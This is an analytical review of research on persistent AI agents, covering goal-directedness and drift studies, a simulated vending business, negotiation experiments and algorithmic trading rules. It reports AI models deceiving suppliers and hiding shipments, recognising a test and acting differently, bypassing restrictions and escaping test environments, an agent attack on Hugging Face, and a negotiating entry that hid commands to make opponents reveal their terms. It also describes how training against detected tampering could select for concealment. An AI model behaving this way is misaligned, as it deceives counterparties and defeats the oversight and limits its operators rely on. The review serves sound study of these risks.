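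Suppose a company wants an AI to write good software. The company can evaluate the software by reading the code and the AI's explanation, or by running the code and seeing what users report in the first hour. It usually learns more by running the code, especially if its staff can no longer judge the AI's decisions by reading about them. But judging the AI by these early results also rewards it for anything that makes the first hour look good, including hiding signs of trouble.

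People will discover some of that trouble weeks later. The company can then label those cases as bad behaviour and train against them. The AI may learn to stop tampering with the measurements, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people will eventually discover. In the second case, its behaviour depends on events weeks later, even though its task lasted only an hour. If the company later trains on problems that took a year to surface, the same process can favour systems that look a year ahead.

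Christiano illustrated this with a population in which 5 percent of systems have long-term goals and 95 percent have short-term ones. If the systems with short-term goals take every chance to tamper and the others wait, punishing the tampering selects for long-term goals.

The result also depends on how many systems are honest. Suppose that out of 100 candidates, 90 are careless and tamper whenever it helps within the task, five are honest and never tamper, and five are cautious and tamper only if nobody will find out later. If each review removes 90 percent of the careless systems, about one remains after two reviews. The honest and cautious systems have then each risen from 5 to 46 percent of the candidates, and more reviews of the same kind won't separate them. Training usually adjusts one system instead of discarding candidates, but the same problem arises if honest and cautious behaviour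 earn the same reward.

In the discussion that followed, one reader doubted that companies would let this happen, because hidden tampering would hurt the company that used the AI, much as a dishonest employee would. The AI would have to hide it almost perfectly to keep managers from worrying. Another reader replied that training away the visible failures would be the cheapest fix and would appear to work, and compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each decision makes sense locally but the harm builds up elsewhere.

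Christiano agreed that tampering would probably affect profits, and thought companies would adopt a technical solution if a fairly easy one existed. Otherwise he expected competition to push them towards training away whatever tampering they could detect. His rough guess was a 40 percent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

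This argument supports premise 5 less than it might seem to, because it doesn't depend on the agent staying in a contest. A model that only drafts settlement offers could develop the same long-term caution if its developers trained it on how cases turned out and later punished any deception they discovered. Screening 100 of its drafts would limit what it could do but wouldn't remove that aim. The training method MONA avoids the pressure Christiano described, because its overseer judges each action without seeing the results.

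### Measuring goal-directedness and drift

Some researchers have tried to measure how strongly language models pursue the goals people give them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate this from ability by asking how much of its ability a model actually uses. Let $R$ be the model's average result on a task, $R_0$ the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ the result it could get by making full use of its abilities. Its goal-directedness is

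$$\frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0}.$$

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random choice gives 15 centimetres on average, and the model measures well enough that it should reach 17. If its towers average 16, it scores one-half.

Most of the eight models tested, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger job. Another test measured persistence more directly by having a tower fall partway through the task, after which the model could rebuild it or give up. The main scores were broadly consistent with alternative measures like this one. In small tasks, goal-directedness can therefore fall short of ability, which is evidence that the two are distinct, though the gap may be smaller in newer models and longer tasks.

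*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some support for Soares. It proposes that persistence and adaptability come before success at long tasks, and tests this with small artificial problems. Scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. But more capable models tend to do better at most things, so the correlation doesn't show that one ability produces the other.

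Other experiments test whether a model keeps to its goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. The models then received news stories and emails that favored the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. When the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, the share of available money that went into the right stocks was 51 to 93 percentage points lower than in runs without this pressure. Telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" reduced the drift substantially. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted somewhat.

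Newer models drift less from their goals. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift*, and all but the oldest of their models showed almost no drift over 30 simulated quarters. The researchers then had these models take over from an older one that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across settings.

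One of their experiments comes closer to testing correction. A model maximized profits for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually succeeded.

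A model that keeps pursuing its old goal after people change its instructions may be resisting correction, or it may have missed the change. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether their model had missed the change or ignored it, because its record also contained 15 quarters of its own profit-seeking decisions. The better result with reasoning suggests that at least part of the failure was inattention. Menon and colleagues also point out that a model that resists drift may be harder to correct if its goal is wrong.

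Different internal processes can also produce the same behaviour, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests in altered environments with attempts to read the model's internal representations. This could help distinguish a model that represents its target from one that repeats a familiar pattern, but a model that represents a target during a task may not keep it afterwards.

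### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests persistence over a much longer task. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, which takes many millions of tokens. It starts with $500 and has to make as much money as it can by finding suppliers, negotiating, setting prices and dealing with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and deliveries may arrive late or not at all.

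By late September 2026, the average final balances of some leading models were as follows, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

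These models can keep a business going through a year of surprises, but they could do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best result here.

Three of the models also ran competing machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with $10,530 on average, while the other two averaged about $8,000 each. The models did not collude, but they all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments, a small example of how a note can keep a practice going throughout a task.

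The testers told the models to make as much money as possible, which set no limit on the amount, but the instruction expired at the end of the year. To find out whether a model had adopted the goal as its own, they would have to change the instruction or see what the model did after the year ended. The benchmark also can't show that a persistent agent is necessary, because it only compares models with each other. It doesn't compare a continuous agent with a system that uses stepwise screening and good notes.

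A low score also doesn't necessarily mean weak persistence. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th after working out that it was in a test. The model recalled details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly. It might have behaved quite differently in a business it believed was real.

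Real businesses are more convincing tests. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models choose their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit in the real world. One early entry, a shop, made four sales and lost $177, and another made two sales and lost $503. Evidently, a model can keep trying to make money for some time without having the skill to succeed.

### Agents that worked around restrictions

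The most direct evidence of persistence comes from incidents the developers did not plan. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described the limited internal use of a model trained to work for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, the company told it to share its results only internally, but the task came with other instructions for participants to publish them. The model spent about an hour getting past a restriction so that it could publish.

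This fits Soares's account of an agent that treats a limit as an obstacle. But the model's target is less clear because its instructions conflicted, and one set made publishing part of the task. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their limits. An agent can therefore overstep because it keeps pursuing its target but loses track of the conditions attached to it. Better memory would address that problem, although the simplest form of premise 5 implies that better memory makes an agent more dangerous.

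OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring that considers whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It does not mention any attempt by the model to prevent the pause. Persistence also contributed to a more serious incident that month, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes a passage in which OpenAI lists "persistence on seemingly impossible tasks" and reward hacking among four patterns behind the agents' behaviour.

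Anthropic reported similar behaviour in October. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of the cases as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. Some had other explanations, such as a model submitting a form several times because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), it also warned that a model's explanations are not a reliable guide to its motives.

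Christiano's argument is relevant to how the companies respond. Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This removes the original incentive for doing so. OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had observed and found that models that did better on them also behaved better in use. That is encouraging, but a model that had learned only to avoid the kinds of failure people notice could show the same improvement.

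Anthropic has also added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment during a task, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent that cared only about finishing its task would have a reason to avoid triggering the classifier, but no reason to keep seeking access after finishing by permitted means. An agent with an open-ended goal could still use more access at that point. Most of the cases that Anthropic classed as persistence began when the agent couldn't finish its assigned task, so they don't show which kind of goal the agent had.

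## Negotiation

The company has good reason to let a persistent agent handle its settlement talks if adapting to the other side wins better terms and nobody could have chosen a good way to adapt before the talks began. Experiments on automated negotiation are relevant to both conditions, because in most of them people fixed the negotiating programs in advance and then let them bargain without help.

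### Prompts written in advance

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) describes a competition, led from MIT, among 253 people from more than 50 countries. Each participant wrote a prompt for a language model and revised it after practice negotiations. The organizers then ran every prompt against every other, as Axelrod had done with programs for the prisoner's dilemma, producing about 120,000 negotiations. All of them used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini.

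Each prompt, together with the model, was a contingent strategy that its author couldn't change once the contest started. The contest covered a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. Entrants had practised negotiating prices and a lease but not a job offer, so a good prompt had to work in a situation its author had not seen.

The scoring combined the value a negotiator claimed for itself, the total value of the deal to both sides, and how the other side felt about the talks. The overall winner's prompt required the model to set its objectives, rank the issues, fix its walk-away price, guess the other side's priorities and compare several strategies before making an offer. The prompt also included safeguards to keep this analysis from the other side. The winning entry reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and beat about 93 percent of entries on value claimed.

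The entry that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made the opposing model reveal what it was willing to offer, then pressed for those terms. It would have won the overall prize if the organizers had counted only the value claimed, but it lost because its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4 percent.

Prompts that stressed warmth led to more deals, and so to more points on average in the lease and job negotiations. But when negotiators reached a deal, warm ones claimed less than others and dominant ones claimed more.

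The organizers resampled results from a preliminary round and found that 100 to 200 negotiations per prompt were usually enough for the same prompt to come first at least 95 percent of the time. People can therefore screen negotiating strategies with a modest number of trials, at least against a known group of opponents. The competition doesn't show how much adapting helped, because every entry could react to its opponent and none could learn from one negotiation to the next.

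### A program that ignores what its opponent wants

A negotiator can adapt successfully without knowing much about the other side. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, describe a program from 2022 that makes no attempt to model its opponent. MiCRO works like this:

1. Before the talks, list every possible deal from best to worst for yourself.
2. On each turn, count how many different offers each side has made.
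3. If you have made no more than your opponent, offer the next deal on your list. Otherwise, repeat one of your earlier offers.
4. Accept any offer that is at least as good for you as the lowest one you are currently ready to make.

It also never offers or accepts a deal that is worse for it than no agreement.

Suppose there are five deals, A to E, and the company prefers them in that order while the other side prefers them in reverse. If both use MiCRO, the company offers A and the other side offers E. Then the company offers B and the other side offers D. The company then offers C, and the other side accepts because C is what it would have offered next. If the other side had repeated E instead of offering D, the company would have stopped conceding.

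MiCRO beat top entrants from several years of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, many of which used machine learning to estimate their opponents' preferences. When its developers entered it in the competition, it came ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. A later analysis nevertheless rated it the best entry of 2022 in game-theoretic terms, because when both negotiators used MiCRO, neither could gain by switching to another entry. *Analysis of Learning Agents in Automated Negotiation* notes that entrants in 2022 could use earlier sessions to adapt to particular opponents, which may have helped some of the programs that finished above MiCRO.

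The competition's test problems may explain much of MiCRO's success. Each side's preferences stay fixed, and the value of a deal is usually the sum of separate values for each issue. Under conditions that usually hold in these problems, MiCRO is provably optimal within a broad class of strategies. Its developers concluded that the problems might be too simple to reward more sophisticated methods, and they don't recommend MiCRO for practical use. A company in a lawsuit can't list every possible settlement, and a new expert report could change how it ranks them halfway through the negotiation.

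Even in these simple problems, MiCRO does better by responding to its opponent than by conceding on a fixed schedule, which an opponent could exploit by waiting. The need for this is clearer with three parties. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered a version that keeps conceding as long as any one opponent has made as many offers as it has. Two negotiators using that rule would keep conceding to match each other while a stubborn third party waited for an offer it liked. The researchers instead chose a version that concedes only if every opponent has kept pace, and it outperformed the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions.

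### Learning from each refusal

Modelling the other players was more useful in a trading game that Qian, Zhu and colleagues designed for *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026). Three players exchange coloured chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for a chip of any other colour. Each player proposes three trades, and the others accept or refuse.

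Qian and colleagues wrote a program that keeps a probability for every combination of values the other players might place on the chips. It assumes that players accept any trade that benefits them. If a player refuses to give up a red chip for a green one, for example, the program rules out all values below 50 cents for red for that player. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain under the remaining possibilities.

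Groups of these programs achieved 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. Groups of people and groups using GPT-4o achieved 54 to 69 percent. The program's strategy is again fixed in advance, but the program updates its beliefs after every reply and needs no goal beyond the end of the game.

However, each kind of player played only against its own kind, so the program's assumption that its opponents would accept every profitable trade was correct. People sometimes refuse a profitable offer that seems unfair, and the program would draw the wrong conclusion from such a refusal.

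The same experiment included a small test of stepwise screening, in which a language model both drafted and judged. Screening did not substantially improve on a single draft for either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models date from 2024, and a stronger judge might have chosen better.

### When rivals compete for the same customer

These negotiators did not risk losing a finished deal to a rival. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) added that risk in a simulated freight market. Nine programs played shippers, who need goods moved, and nine played carriers, who move them. Every shipper negotiated a price with every carrier at the same time, over at most twelve turns. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers, with shippers preferring the lowest agreed price and carriers the highest.

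The programs stayed unchanged throughout. The researchers ran a balanced market and two others in which they removed two of the nine programs from one side, rotating through all 36 possible pairs. The table shows how often five of the carriers found a match and their average earnings above the route's reference price, counting a failure to match as zero.

| Carrier program | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
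|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates a strong program's offers and learns when to accept | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| Predicts the shipper's next offer and optimizes its own | 80%, $84 | 91%, $114 | 69%, $64 |
| Learned by trial and error in one-to-one talks | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Learned by trial and error among rival carriers | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| Concedes by a fixed formula | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

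The program trained in one-to-one talks had learned to hold out for a high price because no rival carrier could undercut it in training. When shippers were scarce, they usually had a cheaper carrier available, and the program's match rate fell from 62 to 16 percent. Its average earnings fell proportionally less, by just over half, because it made about $255 on each deal it closed, compared with about $146 in the balanced market.

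The program trained among rivals kept its match rate above 90 percent but got poor prices. It had never held several negotiations at once during training, so it had not learned to use its other talks as leverage. In the one case the researchers traced in detail, the program was a shipper and opened with an offer close to the most it could pay, which carriers accepted at once.

Both failures came from a mismatch between training and use, so people who screen negotiating strategies need to simulate competing offers and concurrent talks as well as a realistic opponent. Freezing the programs didn't cause the failures, since the two best carriers in the balanced market were also frozen. A program that kept learning might have corrected its prices after losing enough deals, but the tournament did not include one.

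Modelling the opponent helped carriers much more than shippers. The top two programs in the table ranked eighth and seventh of nine as shippers in the balanced market, although the differences among the first eight were not statistically significant. When carriers were scarce, no shipper program did significantly better than any other. A better strategy may help little when the other side has more bargaining power.

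De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Against the top two programs in the table, the models lost 32 of 36 comparisons by a significant margin and won none. They were openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, not frontier models, and ran on a single workstation with one fixed prompt. The largest DeepSeek model nearly always ran out of time. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, made a higher average profit as a shipper than any of the three programs it competed with, but the difference was not significant. The result therefore shows that small specialized programs can beat modest general-purpose language models at haggling over a price. The researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated negotiation software for this industry.

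### The same instructions with a better model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker model in a market with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then bargained for them in the company's Slack channels. Each person had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees exchanged goods according to one of the Opus-only runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

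In the mixed runs, Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

People didn't notice a difference between deals by Opus and deals by Haiku, rating their fairness at an average of 4.05 and 4.06 respectively on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

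Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In the MIT competition, by contrast, results depended on the prompts. Entrants there spent days refining detailed instructions, while Anthropic's employees gave theirs in interviews of less than ten minutes.

These results suggest that much of a negotiator's skill lies in responses that its instructions don't spell out. Choosing the model in advance still screens strategies, but it requires comparing models, because a person who sees only their own deals can't tell what a better agent would have obtained. Anthropic could measure the difference because the same items sold in several runs. The employees had volunteered and the market was not very competitive, so the difference might be larger or smaller in ordinary business.

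### Agents that exceed their budgets

An agent also has to reject deals outside its limits. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models bargaining over cars, electronics and property. Buyers had instructions to reject any price above their budget, and sellers to reject any price below wholesale cost. Buyers broke their limit in 0.4 to 11.8 percent of cases, depending on the model, and sellers in 0.3 to 7.9 percent.

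Buyers never broke their limit when the budget was at or above the retail price. The risk was greatest for people with little money, including when the budget was below the seller's cost and the only correct outcome was no deal. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did worst and also often kept haggling until it ran out of turns. This looks more like a failure to follow instructions than a tendency to pursue a deal at any price, although the experiment can't rule out the latter. All nine models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

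Buyers bargained less when they had larger budgets, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some told the seller their budget and then agreed to pay more than the listed price.

Software outside the model can enforce a spending limit by refusing any payment above it, much as eBay's automatic bidding stops at the buyer's maximum. That would prevent overspending but not poor bargaining below the limit. The company could address both problems by setting a firm maximum and hiding it from the negotiating model until an offer needs checking.

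### When a binding limit wins better terms

In some negotiations, a negotiator's limit is more useful if the other side knows about it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), with the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 by paying more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the buyer would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet and would accept $16,000 has no better option than to take that price.

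The buyer gains by giving up the ability to adapt. Without the bet, the seller could hold out for $19,000 and expect the buyer to give in eventually. For the same reason, revealing a budget can help or hurt the buyer. The seller may raise the price after learning that the buyer can afford $20,000, or lower it after learning that the buyer cannot agree to more than $16,000.

The limit can discourage the seller from insisting on a higher price even if the buyer's agent sometimes breaks it. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $15,000. Selling for $16,000 gains the seller $1,000 for certain. Insisting on $18,000 gains $3,000 if the agent gives in and nothing if it leaves. Insisting is worthwhile only if the agent gives in more than a third of the time, which is well above the rates Zhu and colleagues found.

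Commitment becomes dangerous when both sides can do it. Suppose a settlement would save two parties $100,000 between them. Two flexible negotiators split this evenly, and one who commits to taking $80,000 leaves a flexible opponent with $20,000. If both commit, the talks fail and neither saves anything. Write $p$ for the chance that the other side has committed. Committing is then better on average if

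$$80{,}000(1-p)>50{,}000(1-p)+20{,}000p,$$

which is true when $p$ is below 60 percent. If each side commits independently with exactly that probability, neither can gain by changing its approach, but the talks fail 36 percent of the time. Each side saves $32,000 on average, compared with $50,000 if both stay flexible.

Schelling pointed out that people can also commit by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analysed a business version of this, in which the owners of competing firms choose how to pay their managers.

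Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $40 per unit, and the market price is $100 minus the number of units they sell between them. If both managers maximize profit, each firm sells 20 units and earns $400. Now suppose the first firm's owner bases the manager's pay five-eighths on profit and three-eighths on sales revenue. That manager will act as if each unit cost only $25. Knowing this, the second firm cuts its output to 15 units, while the first sells 30. The first firm's profit rises to $450, and the second's falls to $225.

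The first owner therefore makes more profit by hiring someone who doesn't pursue profit alone. But the second owner has the same incentive, and if both set their managers' pay this way, each firm sells 24 units and earns only $288. When firms instead sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, owners do better to discourage their managers from chasing sales, which keeps prices higher for both.

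In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz describe the choice of an AI negotiator as a game that people play before their agents meet. In one of their invented examples, each party chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weaker, cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Both choose cheap models, the second party adds the tool, and each receives a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would have earned 3.91 and 4.23. Competition in this example leads to weaker agents than the parties would jointly prefer, though different costs could reverse that.

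A commitment changes the other side's behaviour only if they can see it and believe it is hard to undo. A frozen program could meet both conditions if the other side can inspect it and its owner cannot replace it during the talks. An agent that reconsiders its position after every message would find it harder to commit, unless something outside its control holds it to a limit.

The company could bind its negotiator to a maximum of $2 million and show the other side the instruction. But it could not then settle for $2.2 million if a new expert report raised the likely award at trial to $4 million. It could add an exception for new evidence, but that would give the other side a stronger reason to commission such a report.

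## Trading

Trading firms routinely test complete strategies before using them, and EU law requires it. They do so even though trading looks like the clearest case for premises 3 and 4, that independent proposals scored in advance cannot deliver the required performance and that only an agent that stays in the task can adapt. A firm's programs trade all day with rivals that are usually anonymous, some of which react within microseconds, and short-term profits come largely at other traders' expense.

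### Tests, limits and a stop switch

Consider a program that buys a share when its price falls 2 percent below its average over the past hour, sells when the price recovers, and closes all its positions at the end of the day. This is a contingent strategy, and a firm can check it in stages:

1. Run it on recorded prices and add up the profits and losses it would have made. Traders call this a backtest.
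2. Run it in a simulated market, where other programs respond to its orders.
3. Let it trade small amounts of real money.
4. Increase the amounts, with fixed limits on order size, total holdings and losses.
5. Keep a switch that can stop it at any time.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) makes much of this compulsory, although its tests concern orderly behaviour, not profit. Before using or substantially updating a trading algorithm, a firm must test it away from its live systems to check that it does nothing unintended and keeps working in stressed markets. A designated person must authorize it, and the firm must limit the algorithm's orders and positions.

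Once the program is running, the firm has to block orders with abnormal prices or sizes, generate alerts within five seconds of a problem, and be able to cancel all unfilled orders at once. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable it until a staff member turns it back on. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so the firm also needs a plan for managing the positions that remain.

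ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, explains how these rules apply to newer systems. It recommends that firms consider a new test whenever they retrain a machine learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. If an algorithm sets an order's price, quantity or timing, the rules apply even when a trader approves each one, which is a form of stepwise screening. They don't apply to an algorithm that only points out opportunities, provided that no algorithm carries out the trade.

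The main US rule, Rule 15c3-5, concentrates on the controls around a strategy. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, including those who pass on customers' orders. Their controls must address erroneous and duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. *Market Access Rule*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, describes periodic tests of these controls as the basis for a yearly certification by the chief executive. FINRA lists several failings, including unreasonable limits and weak procedures for ensuring that temporary changes to limits expire.

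### Knight Capital

Testing is useful only if the tested program is the one that runs. In July 2012, the US broker Knight Capital prepared new code for the software that sent its customers' orders to the market. Feldman explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* that a technician failed to copy the code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server had once counted completed purchases so that it would stop when it had filled an order. Knight had since moved the counter and never retested the code without it.

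On August 1, new orders set off the old function. According to the SEC, the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million.

Even a perfect test of the new code would have missed this. Comparing the code on every server with the tested version would have revealed the problem before the market opened. A separate limit of 1,000 orders for each customer order would also have helped, because at the average rate it would have stopped the software in under two and a half minutes.

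### The best of many worthless strategies

Backtests can mislead even when the right program runs. One reason is that trying many strategies on the same history rewards luck.

Traders often score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of cash, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, but with $Y$ years of data its measured annual ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{Y}$. If a firm tests $N$ independent worthless strategies, the best one has an expected ratio of about

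$$\frac{E_N}{\sqrt{Y}},$$

where $E_N$ is the same number as for the best of $N$ drafts, 3.24 when there are 1,000. Over five years of data, the best of them will therefore have a ratio of about 1.45, which would be an excellent result if it were real. Ten years of data would only lower this to about 1.0.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). It compares the winning strategy with the expected best of the worthless ones instead of with zero:

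$$\mathrm{DSR}=\Phi\left(\frac{(\hat S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\hat S+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\hat S^2}}\right)$$

$\hat S$ is the winner's measured daily ratio, $S_0$ is the daily ratio expected from the best strategy by luck, and $T$ is the number of days. The skewness $\gamma_3$ describes how lopsided the returns are, and the kurtosis $\gamma_4$ describes how often extreme returns occur. As before, $\Phi$ gives the area under the bell curve.

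Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years, with normally distributed returns. That is more than four standard errors above zero, which would be the right comparison if the firm had tried only one strategy. But it is only about 1.2 standard errors above the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce among 1,000. The formula gives 0.89, and the ratio would have to be about 2.2 to reach the usual standard of 0.95.

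The correction works only if the firm reports every attempt. If it reported only 20 of its 1,000 attempts, the same strategy would pass easily. Counting attempts is also difficult when many strategies are near copies of one another, since these aren't independent.

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) reports 982 exploratory tests of language models trading around companies' earnings announcements. Of these, 151 passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, compared with about 49 expected by chance. The largest group of passing tests came from 2020, when buying before every announcement would also have passed. The excess over chance therefore didn't mean that the models had any skill.

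### Prices that would have moved

The other reason is that a backtest, like ordinary regret, leaves out other people's reactions. It uses recorded prices as if the firm's trades would not have changed them.

Testers can allow for part of the reaction. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, adds a cost to each order equal to the share's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. For example, if volatility is 2 percent and an order makes up 1 percent of the day's volume, the extra cost is

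$$2\%\times\sqrt{0.01}=0.2\%.$$

A strategy that earns 0.3 percent per trade before trading costs still makes a profit with small orders, but it loses money at 4 percent of daily volume, where the cost is 0.4 percent. A small live trial could therefore succeed even though the same strategy would fail with larger orders. The cost formula also doesn't predict what rivals will do if they recognize the strategy and start trading against it.

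Other users of the same program can move prices too. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day tournament in which 3,505 agents, all using the same language model, traded real cryptocurrency. On March 1, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. A backtest of one agent would have left out the effect of the other 1,543 agents' purchases on the price.

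### Language models as traders

The startup Nof1 runs a series of live contests called Alpha Arena. In October 2025, it gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days without human help. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four had between $4,126 and $5,799. Together the models lost about 30 percent of the $60,000.

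Partway through, two models had more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same assets, with similar borrowing and trading frequency. The random trades matched the best model's result at that point about 10 percent of the time. Among six independent random traders, at least one would do that well 47 percent of the time.

Nof1 then ran four contests at once in US technology shares, each with eight models trading for two weeks. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests, but they covered the same two weeks and the same kind of shares, so they are much weaker evidence of skill than four separate periods would be.

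Trading agents have done better in some tests. In *StockBench* (2025), most models beat the 0.4 percent return from buying and holding shares over four months, and several earned more than 2 percent. *When Agents Trade* (2025) also reports that agents often beat buying and holding in live markets. But one of its agent designs lost 39 percent on Tesla shares with one model and gained 22 percent with another.

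Wang's results suggest how much of this could be chance. Wang ran six models from four companies through three periods of the US stock market, for 91 runs in all. Runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed finished an average of 5.2 percentage points apart after roughly a year. If such gaps grow with the square root of time, they would average about 3 points after four months, which is more than a typical lead in *StockBench*.

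The table shows average returns for three of Wang's models when the test hid company names and dates. Sonnet had only one run per period.

| Trader | 2020 crash and rebound | 2022 falling market | 2026 rising market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |
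| Fund tracking the S&P 500 index | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |

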